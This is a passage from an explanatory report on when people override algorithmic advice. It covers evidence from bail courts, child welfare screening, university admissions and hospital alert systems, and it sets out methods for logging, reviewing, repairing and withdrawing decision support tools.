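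The weaker judges also detained more low-risk people after hearing about another defendant who had been arrested for serious violence while on release, with no measurable reduction in misconduct. For most of these judges, private information introduced more error than it corrected.

Ten per cent of 62 judges is about six people, and the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify them reliably, so a court couldn't use this study to decide which judges should be allowed to override the program. The result also depends on extrapolating from lenient judges to a release rate of 100 per cent. Angelova and colleagues got similar results with several methods of extrapolation and several definitions of misconduct. Simple best and worst cases for how the detained defendants would have behaved were too far apart to be useful, since anywhere from none to 98 per cent of the judges could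 have been worse than the program.

### Why the court studies seem to disagree

Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the judge in Dane County did better than the tool. They tested the tool's actual recommendations, including its strict cut-off for cash bail. Angelova and colleagues studied a different program in a city and found that it did better than most judges, but they set the cut-off aside and tested only whether the program ranked people better than each judge did.

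A program can rank defendants well by risk and still recommend detaining too many of them. A judge who predicts less accurately than the program can then still be sensible to override it and release some defendants. Raising the risk threshold for detention would correct the problem and leave the judge less reason to override.

Other evidence supports the view that ranking defendants by risk is the weaker part of judges' decisions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study by Kleinberg and colleagues in which judges released defendants with a 75 per cent predicted risk of misconduct almost as often as those with a 48 per cent risk. Stricter judges jailed additional defendants from across the whole range of risk instead of concentrating on the riskiest. In simulations, the researchers' algorithm could have cut misconduct by up to 24.7 per cent, or the number of people in jail by up to 41.9 per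 cent.

Those results are for a hypothetical in which an algorithm makes every decision, and they rely on assumptions about how people whom even lenient judges detained would have behaved if released. Rambachan reanalysed the same data with weaker assumptions and estimated that at least 20 per cent of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting risk. Replacing these judges' decisions only where they made such mistakes would have improved outcomes. Whether replacing all their decisions would help depended on how one weighed detention against misconduct.

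### Do people notice bad advice?

An override is most valuable when the advice is badly wrong, but the evidence on whether people catch such cases is mixed. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2020 study by Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues of a child welfare hotline, where staff decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. Staff were less likely to follow the program when the risk score it displayed was incorrect, even though an override could require a supervisor's approval.

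This is some of the best evidence that experienced staff can act as a check on a faulty program. These staff could hear the caller and look into the family's history, so they had information that could contradict a score that made no sense. The physicians in the heart-sound experiment, who often followed the failing program, had only a recording and a picture.

Human monitors can also intervene in the wrong places. Lee and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova in which monitors were less likely to step in when the recommendation was least accurate. Suppose 90 recommendations are wrong by one unit each and ten are wrong by ten units each, for a total error of 190 units. A monitor who fully corrects 18 of the small errors removes 18 units of error. If she instead corrected all ten large errors and eight small ones, she would remove 108 units with the same number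 of interventions, so counting interventions would not reveal the difference.

### Admissions officers and two different scores

Lee and colleagues ran a field experiment at a selective American university during the 2022 admissions round. Two models, trained on slightly different sets of past applicants, gave each of 19,545 applications a score from 1 to 10. They were about equally accurate overall but gave different scores to 73 per cent of applicants. For each application, admissions officers saw the score from one randomly chosen model.

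Among the 14,305 applicants whom the two models scored differently, showing officers the higher score raised the chance of admission by an estimated 0.42 percentage points, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The arbitrary difference between the models therefore had little effect on the officers' decisions.

The experiment rules out an effect much larger than one percentage point. But only about 4 per cent of these applicants were admitted, so a one-point effect would still raise an applicant's chances by about a quarter. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their sample can't detect smaller effects.

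The study also can't show why the effect was so small. The officers may have paid little attention to the score, or they may have used it while allowing for some error. If they ignored it, they avoided its mistakes but got no benefit from it. The score was a rough guide to which files deserved attention, not a recommendation to admit or reject, so decisions that departed from it weren't overrides in the strict sense. Since there is no agreed list of the applicants who should have been admitted, the study can't show whether the officers' independence improved the class.

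### Is the combination better than either alone?

A person and a decision support system together can make worse decisions than the better of the two would make alone, so a fair test compares the combination with that better performer. If a hospital repeated Jacobs's experiment on psychiatric treatments but compared the assisted clinicians only with unaided ones, it would find no harm and miss that the program alone did better.

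A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues examined combinations of humans and AI. Wang and Baiocchi (2026) cite it in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* among the research on how people and algorithms can work together badly, including when people rely on advice too much or too little.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a meta-analysis by Viljoen and colleagues of 22 non-randomized studies of risk assessment in courts. Introducing risk assessment was associated with 37 per cent lower odds of imprisonment and 15 per cent lower odds of reoffending. More than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, for instance because other reforms may have taken effect at the same time. The Dane County trial is therefore more informative, despite its smaller size.

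Even a randomised trial can mismeasure the effect of advice if people's behaviour changes as they get used to it. A doctor may check the advice carefully in the first month and accept it without checking in the sixth. A judge who sees a score in half of her cases may learn which factors affect it and apply the same reasoning in the other half, which would make the advice look less useful than it is. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with this problem.

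One proposed design randomises decision-makers instead of cases. Some would always have the system's advice, some would never have it, some would start receiving it at different times, and some would lose it at different times. Comparing new users with long-standing ones would show how habit changes the effect of the advice. Comparing people who have just lost the advice with people who never had it would show whether using the system has improved or weakened users' own judgement. If advice improves decisions by five percentage points on first use but only by two after six months, a hospital should examine how its doctors' use of the advice has changed before blaming the program.

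### Accuracy, fairness and legitimacy

Net benefit doesn't measure how errors are distributed between groups. In the example at the start, people rejected half of the false alarms, which left 95 needless actions. Suppose the 190 false alarms were split equally between two groups, and people rejected 80 per cent of those in one group but only 20 per cent in the other. The total would still be 95 and the net benefit still 0.032, but one group would be subject to 19 needless actions and the other to 76.

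Overrides have narrowed racial disparities in some settings and widened them in others. According to Lee and colleagues, a study by Cheng and colleagues of child-protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, found that the algorithm alone would have left a gap of 20 per cent between the rates at which Black and white children were referred for investigation, compared with 9 per cent under the workers' decisions. In Kentucky, Albright found that judges overrode the recommended bail terms in favour of harsher ones more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants. Human discretion does not in itself prevent discrimination, so an organisation has to check its own overrides.

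A smaller gap in investigation rates between groups doesn't prove that decisions are better. If more children in one group are in danger, equal rates of investigation could leave some of them unprotected. Some definitions of fairness also conflict, because when base rates differ, no imperfect program can make both its error rates and the reliability of its alarms equal across groups. Suppose a program catches 80 per cent of real events and raises false alarms in 10 per cent of other cases, in two groups with base rates of 10 and 30 per cent. Its error rates are the same in both groups, but 47 per cent of its alarms are correct in the first group and 77 per cent in the second.

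Accuracy and fairness sometimes improve together. The judges who beat the program in Angelova and colleagues' study did better on both measures. The algorithm in Kleinberg and colleagues' simulations reduced both misconduct and racial disparities.

Some overrides express a disagreement about values, and scoring them as predictions ignores the reason for them. Stevenson and Doleac found that judges in Virginia gave lenient sentences to many young offenders with high risk scores. Youth makes reoffending more likely, but many people also think it makes an offender less to blame. These overrides are mistakes when measured by reoffending, but a judge who is allowed to consider blame in sentencing can reasonably defend them.

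In the city Angelova and colleagues studied, the law allows bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so accuracy is a fair test of their overrides. Most of the judges fail it. Where the law allows other aims, the judge should state which one justified the override. Otherwise nobody can tell whether the override reflects mercy towards a young offender, a poor estimate of his risk, or prejudice.

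Another argument is that a person facing jail is entitled to a decision by another person, even a less accurate one. This argument is strongest when the judge listens to the defendant and can change her mind. In the city's bail court, judges generally decided from the written report before the hearing. The defendant then appeared by video for less than five minutes, and the judge typically asked no questions, so he had hardly any chance to give her information the program didn't have.

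## Using overrides to correct the system

A hospital that finds its surgeons often reject a program's advice to operate still has to find out why, because each possible cause needs a different fix. The program may be wrong, or the surgeons may have information the program lacks, weigh the harms differently, or dismiss the advice without reading it.

### What to record

| Record | Why it matters |
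|---|---|
| The advice and the version of the system | Identifies the rule or model to repair |
| The probability and the threshold | Separates disagreement about the risk from disagreement about the harms |
| The facts on the screen | Shows what the user could have learned from the system |
| The user's action, including delay or partial acceptance | Separates overrides from their look-alikes |
| The reason | Suggests where to look for the fault |
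| The time between display and response | Helps to find advice that nobody read |
| The outcome, and any treatment before it | Shows whether the event was coming, or whether treatment may have prevented it |

The hospital should record the same things when people follow the advice, or it will have nothing to compare the overrides with.

ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025), part of the US certification rules for medical records software, sets a lower minimum for user feedback on rule-based advice: the intervention, the action taken, any feedback, the user, the date and the location. A log with only these fields would omit the probability, the time taken and the outcome. ONC's *HTI-5 Final Rule* has since removed or revised many certification requirements, so a hospital should decide what it needs to record.

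The reasons users give for overrides are the least reliable part of the log. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers more than four million overrides at two Saudi hospitals. Users gave no reason for 37.7 per cent of them, and for another 43.3 per cent they chose "physician approved override", which does not explain why the alert was overridden. They typed a comment in fewer than one case in 200, and 68 per cent of those comments were meaningless characters.

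The few real comments can still help identify faulty alert rules. Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2018), in *Cranky comments*, read override comments on 120 alert rules and judged that 62 rules were broken and 13 could be improved. They then tested ways of finding the faulty rules automatically. Ranking rules by their number of comments put only 8 faulty ones in the top 20, fewer than expected by chance. Ranking them by irritated words in the comments put 16 there. A hospital with little money can therefore start by searching its comments for angry language.

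### Choosing cases to review

Reviewing only overrides misses bad advice that people followed. Suppose a system handles 10,000 cases a month, and reviewers check a random sample of the recommendations people overrode and another of those they followed.

| | Cases | Reviewed | Wrong advice found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to act, overridden | 400 | 100 | 30 | 120 |
| Advice to act, followed | 600 | 100 | 10 | 60 |
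| Advice to hold back, followed | 9,000 | 200 | 2 | 90 |

More than half of the estimated 270 errors are in cases without an override. The last estimate is very rough, because finding two errors in 200 cases is consistent with anything from about 11 to 320 errors in 9,000. Reviewers could improve it by checking more cases just below the threshold, where mistakes are most likely to change the advice. They should judge each case before learning what the user did or how the case turned out.

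Override records can't reveal an alert that fails to appear, because users have nothing to override. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) found that such failures were particularly hard to detect and that malfunctions often lasted a long time. Common causes included software upgrades, changed codes and accidentally disabled rules. Counting each rule's alerts daily is a simple safeguard, because a sudden fall to zero is easy to see.

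### Matching the repair to the cause

| Cause | Typical evidence | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| System error | The rule used a wrong fact, or the probability is wrong for similar cases | Fix the rule or model |
| Private information | The user knew something relevant that the system did not | Add the variable, or a way to enter it |
| Different values | The user accepts the probability but would act at a different one | Revisit the threshold |
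| Inattention | Very fast responses, or the same response to every alert | Change the display, its timing or its audience |

Reviewers should look for system errors first, because a broken rule can also cause inattention. A fast response alone is weak evidence of inattention, since a doctor who has seen the same alert for the same patient five times may need only two seconds to reject it correctly.

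Overrides can reveal the threshold that people actually use. Suppose a system recommends surgery when the risk is above 10 per cent, but surgeons reject most of its advice to operate when the risk is between 10 and 25 per cent and follow nearly all of it above 25. If the probabilities are accurate and the surgeons have no extra information, their threshold is about 25 per cent. This means they treat the benefit of a timely operation as about three times the harm of a needless one, whereas the system's threshold implies a ratio of nine. The hospital has to decide which ratio is right for its patients, and should not copy the surgeons' ratio just to reduce the number of overrides.

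Some overrides have none of these causes. If a user had the same facts and values as the system but judged badly, the user needs training and the system should stay as it is.

### Finding the worst alerts at the Mayo Clinic

Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, examined about 1,500 kinds of pop-up alert used at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, between January and June 2023. They counted an alert as overridden if nobody acted on it, even if nobody had read it.

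Eleven of the 1,500 alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Eight of these had steady override rates that averaged 95 per cent. The researchers showed these eight to a panel of more than 30 doctors, nurses, pharmacists and technical staff, who traced three to faulty design, one to overlapping work and four to regulation. One of these alerts asked doctors to check a new patient's usual medicines, but it appeared if a doctor opened the list before the pharmacist had finished with it. Staff took no action on 299,523 of its 303,166 appearances. Alerts required by regulation are harder to fix, because a hospital may have to show them even if they change nothing.

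The other three alerts had risen sharply. One warned that a patient was not under the right isolation precautions for an infection. It jumped in April 2023 and came to account for almost 10 per cent of overrides. Technical staff found no error in its logic and no recent change to it. Interviews revealed that the clinic had stopped requiring everyone to wear masks around that time, and that bedside nurses did not consider monitoring isolation part of their job.

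Al Wahsh and colleagues recommended sending the alert silently to infection control administrators instead. They describe the result as an improvement but give no figures from after the change. Their method is good at finding alerts that need attention, but it does not show whether patients benefited from the change.

*VUMC Clickbusters program helps reduce EHR alerts* (VUMC News, 2022) describes a programme at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in which volunteers reviewed 84 alerts in 2020. The hospital turned off 10, modified 42 and kept 32 as they were, and pop-up alerts fell by 15 per cent. The 32 unchanged alerts matter too, because a review that always ends in removal doesn't test whether an alert is useful.

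### Allergy alerts for drugs the patient has already had

*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) studied 101,492 drug allergy alerts at a hospital in Alabama in 2023. Prescribers overrode 98.9 per cent of them. Only 9.7 per cent were for the exact drug listed as the patient's allergy, and the rest were for related drugs.

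Masud and colleagues found that in 70 per cent of alerts the patient had received the drug before, and in 52 per cent they had received it after the allergy was recorded. They suggest that the hospital could suppress between 52 and 70 per cent of the alerts by adding this history to the rule, but they have not tried it.

Nobody could have identified these alerts from the override rate alone, because it was 98.9 per cent for drugs the patient had received before and 98.8 per cent for the others. If prescribers were overriding alerts mainly because they knew the patient tolerated the drug, the gap should be much larger, so many were probably overriding out of habit.

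This habit also weakens the evidence for suppression. A patient may have received the drug previously only because someone overrode an alert without thinking, and the study did not check whether the patient then had a reaction. Some drugs, such as the antibiotic vancomycin, can cause a reaction in people who tolerated them before.

The hospital should also look at the alerts that prescribers accepted. They accepted only 1,074, and 718 of these were for drugs the patient had already received. Suppressing all alerts for previously received drugs would remove two-thirds of the alerts that changed a prescription. Reviewing those 718 cases first would show whether the changes were needed.

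### What doctors did and wrote inside a blood pressure alert

*User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (Samal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analysed an alert for patients with chronic kidney disease and high blood pressure that had been part of a randomised trial in 15 American clinics. When a doctor opened the patient's chart, the alert proposed a drug or a higher dose, a blood test and a kidney specialist's opinion. The doctor had to accept the alert, defer it or give a reason for overriding it before continuing.

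The alert appeared 1,243 times. Doctors overrode it 742 times (59.6 per cent) and deferred it 182 times (14.6 per cent). In 650 of the overrides, they said they would measure the blood pressure again, read the chart or talk to the patient. These doctors were mostly postponing the decision, as expected at the start of an appointment.

Doctors also wrote 98 comments, including examples of all the main kinds of problem.

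| Comment | Likely problem | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| "Does not have CKD" (chronic kidney disease) | System error | Check how the rule identifies the disease |
| "angioedema to ACE!" (dangerous swelling after a similar drug) | Information missing from the allergy list | Record the reaction and use it |
| "pt is elderly and within range of SBP <160" | A different threshold | Reconsider the blood pressure limit for older patients |
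| "Never met him yet. This field is too early" | Bad timing | Show the alert later |

Forcing a response also caused mistakes. In four cases, doctors appear to have prescribed a drug by accident, and the patients pointed out the error.

Yet doctors in the intervention group placed orders in line with the alert's advice for 49.9 per cent of patients, compared with 34.6 per cent in the group whose doctors did not see it, and blood pressure improved. Many doctors apparently rejected the pop-up and followed the advice later in the visit. A hospital that had removed the alert because of its 60 per cent override rate would have lost these benefits. Samal and colleagues concluded that the alert came too early and that advice about a specialist should appear separately, but they did not change the alert.

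### When good advice prevents its own evidence

Outcomes can also mislead. Suppose a system raises 100 true alarms, people act on 80 of them, and acting prevents the event 75 per cent of the time.

| | Events that were coming | Events recorded |
|---|---|---|
| People acted | 80 | 20 |
| People overrode the advice | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 40 |

In the record, the 60 prevented events look like false alarms. If the system also raised 400 real false alarms, 100 of its 500 alarms (20 per cent) were right, but only 40 (8 per cent) appear right in the record. A model retrained on this record would estimate the risk in such cases to be below a 10 per cent threshold and recommend not acting. If people followed that recommendation, all 100 events would happen, 60 more than before.

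The same record can make overrides look worse than they were. If people also acted on 80 per cent of the false alarms, they acted in 400 cases, with 20 events, a rate of 5 per cent. They overrode the advice in the other 100 cases, also with 20 events, a rate of 20 per cent. The overrides appear to be concentrated in the most dangerous cases, although both groups started with the same risk.

If the hospital knows how often the action works, it can correct its count of events to include those the action prevented. If 20 events occurred despite a 75 per cent success rate, then 20 / 0.25 = 80 would have occurred without the action. But if the hospital wrongly assumed a success rate of 50 per cent, it would estimate only 40. Direct evidence is better when it exists. For example, a surgeon who removes an inflamed appendix knows that the alarm was correct even though the appendix never burst.

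### Advice that confirms itself

Advice to withhold treatment can cause the predicted outcome. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) describe a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with advanced cancer. The hospital builds a model to predict who will live for six months and treats only those with the best prospects. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they no longer get treatment, even though their tumours respond better to radiotherapy.

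Invented survival figures show the effect.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumour | 70% survive | 70% survive |
| Fast-growing tumour | 50% survive | 30% survive |

The model separates the two groups better than before because using it has further worsened the prospects of the group that was already worse off. A hospital that checks only how well the model ranks patients would count this as a success.

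A model's accuracy can also fall because using it helps patients. If nobody received treatment before and the hospital starts treating high-risk patients, their outcomes improve and the model separates them less well from low-risk patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out when a change in this separation is good or bad, assuming two groups of patients and an earlier policy of treating everyone or no one.

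| Treatment before | Who gets treatment now | Better separation means | Worse separation means |
|---|---|---|---|
| No one | High-risk patients | Harm | Benefit |
| Everyone | High-risk patients | Benefit | Harm |
| No one | Patients with good prospects | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone | Patients with good prospects | Harm | Benefit |

They also show that, in this setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after the hospital starts using it has not changed outcomes, and so has not helped anyone decide. A hospital therefore can't judge a system's value from its accuracy in use. It needs to compare patients' outcomes with and without the advice, preferably in a randomised trial.

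### Copying people's mistakes and chasing their overrides

A developer might train a system on people's choices instead of outcomes, counting each override as proof of bad advice. Masud and colleagues warn that this can perpetuate poor decisions. At their hospital, a program that labelled every allergy alert as useless would predict prescribers' responses with 98.9 per cent accuracy. It would also suppress every warning of a life-threatening reaction, 98.5 per cent of which prescribers overrode. Training on reviewed cases is safer than training on unreviewed responses.

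Another tempting correction is to lower the threshold because people ignore some alarms. Suppose 50 events are coming in 1,000 cases.

| | True alarms | False alarms | Share acted on | Events acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 45 | 190 | 80% | 36 |
| Lower threshold, as the designer expects | 48 | 430 | 80% | 38 |
| Lower threshold, after people lose patience | 48 | 430 | 60% | 29 |

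A designer who responds to the last row by lowering the threshold again will produce even more false alarms and probably more overrides. The figures are invented, but Wang and Baiocchi use the same mechanism in a mathematical model of alert fatigue, where each wrong recommendation that people see makes them less likely to follow the next one. This effect is an assumption, and it depends on people soon learning which advice was wrong. The possibility is still a good reason to find out why people override before changing the threshold.

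### How reliance changes with use

A correction can also fail because people have already learned to trust or ignore the system. In their 2026 proposal for trials, Wang and Baiocchi split the overall effect of advice into an immediate effect on first use and a habituation effect from repeated use. They call any lasting change in people's unaided decisions the skilling effect.

Separating the initial effect of advice from the effect of habituation matters because they call for different remedies. If advice lowers accuracy by two percentage points at first but habituation adds five, the overall gain is three points, and users should practise on old cases before using the system on real ones. If advice raises accuracy at first but habituation lowers it, users may be trusting the system too much or ignoring it. Interviews can help to show which. Further training may then help, and so may giving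 advice only in the cases where it is most useful.

Trials that randomly show advice in some of each person's cases can misjudge these habits, because people don't use the system as much as they would in normal practice. In Wang and Baiocchi's model of growing automation bias, a long trial underestimates the overall effect by

(1 − p) × (2a − 1) × b

Here p is the share of cases with advice, a is the share of recommendations that are right, and b is how much constant use raises the chance of following the advice. If p is 50 per cent, a is 90 per cent and b is 20 percentage points, the trial underestimates the gain in accuracy by 8 percentage points.

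Wang and Baiocchi's design with staggered starts and stops avoids this bias but needs many participants. In their simulations of automation bias, it needed about 175 decision-makers to estimate the overall effect more accurately than the simpler trial when b was 20 points, 830 when b was 10 and 3,700 when b was 5. Few hospitals have that many surgeons. However, the simpler trial has no straightforward way to measure habituation or skilling.

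The design also assumes that the system stays the same throughout the trial. A hospital that repairs its system every month can't tell whether users are adapting or the advice is improving. It should group repairs into numbered versions and record how many recommendations each user has seen. After a major repair, it should measure reliance again, because users may keep ignoring an alert that now works.

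### When to suspend or withdraw a system

A hospital should suspend a system at once if a fault could cause serious harm before anyone can review it. Examples include a broken data feed, a sudden unexplained change in the number of alarms, and a wrong dose in a preselected order. Staff need to know that the advice has stopped, because they may otherwise take silence to mean a patient is safe.

For less urgent problems, the hospital should decide in advance what result would lead it to suspend the alarms. If the threshold for acting is 10 per cent, following alarms is worthwhile only if more than one in ten is true. Suppose reviewers check 100 randomly chosen alarms, using evidence that treatment could not have removed. If four or fewer are true, the real share is probably below 10 per cent, and the hospital should suspend the alarms until someone fixes them.

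A high override rate does not by itself justify withdrawing a system, as the blood pressure alert shows, and neither does a fall in accuracy. The best reason to withdraw a system is that people decide better without it in a fair comparison and repairs have not helped. A system should also be withdrawn if nobody is responsible for maintaining it. Al Wahsh and colleagues found that alerts need an owner among the staff who use them, because practice keeps changing after launch.

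Withdrawal can be partial. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a medical centre where doctors received an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92 per cent of them clinically insignificant. The centre rolled the system back and redesigned it, which cut the number of alerts by 75 per cent.

Hospitals can also remove alerts in stages. According to Relias Media's *Hospital Sharply Reduces CDS Alerts to Address Clinician Concerns*, the American hospital group IU Health first removed about 10 rules and watched for harm for a month. After seeing none, it removed up to about 30 at a time and turned some others into messages that don't interrupt. A month is long enough to notice common problems but not rare ones. If an alert would have appeared 300 times in that month and no harm was seen, removing it could still harm one patient in 100. The hospital can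 keep running a withdrawn rule silently to identify patients who would have triggered the alert and follow them for longer.
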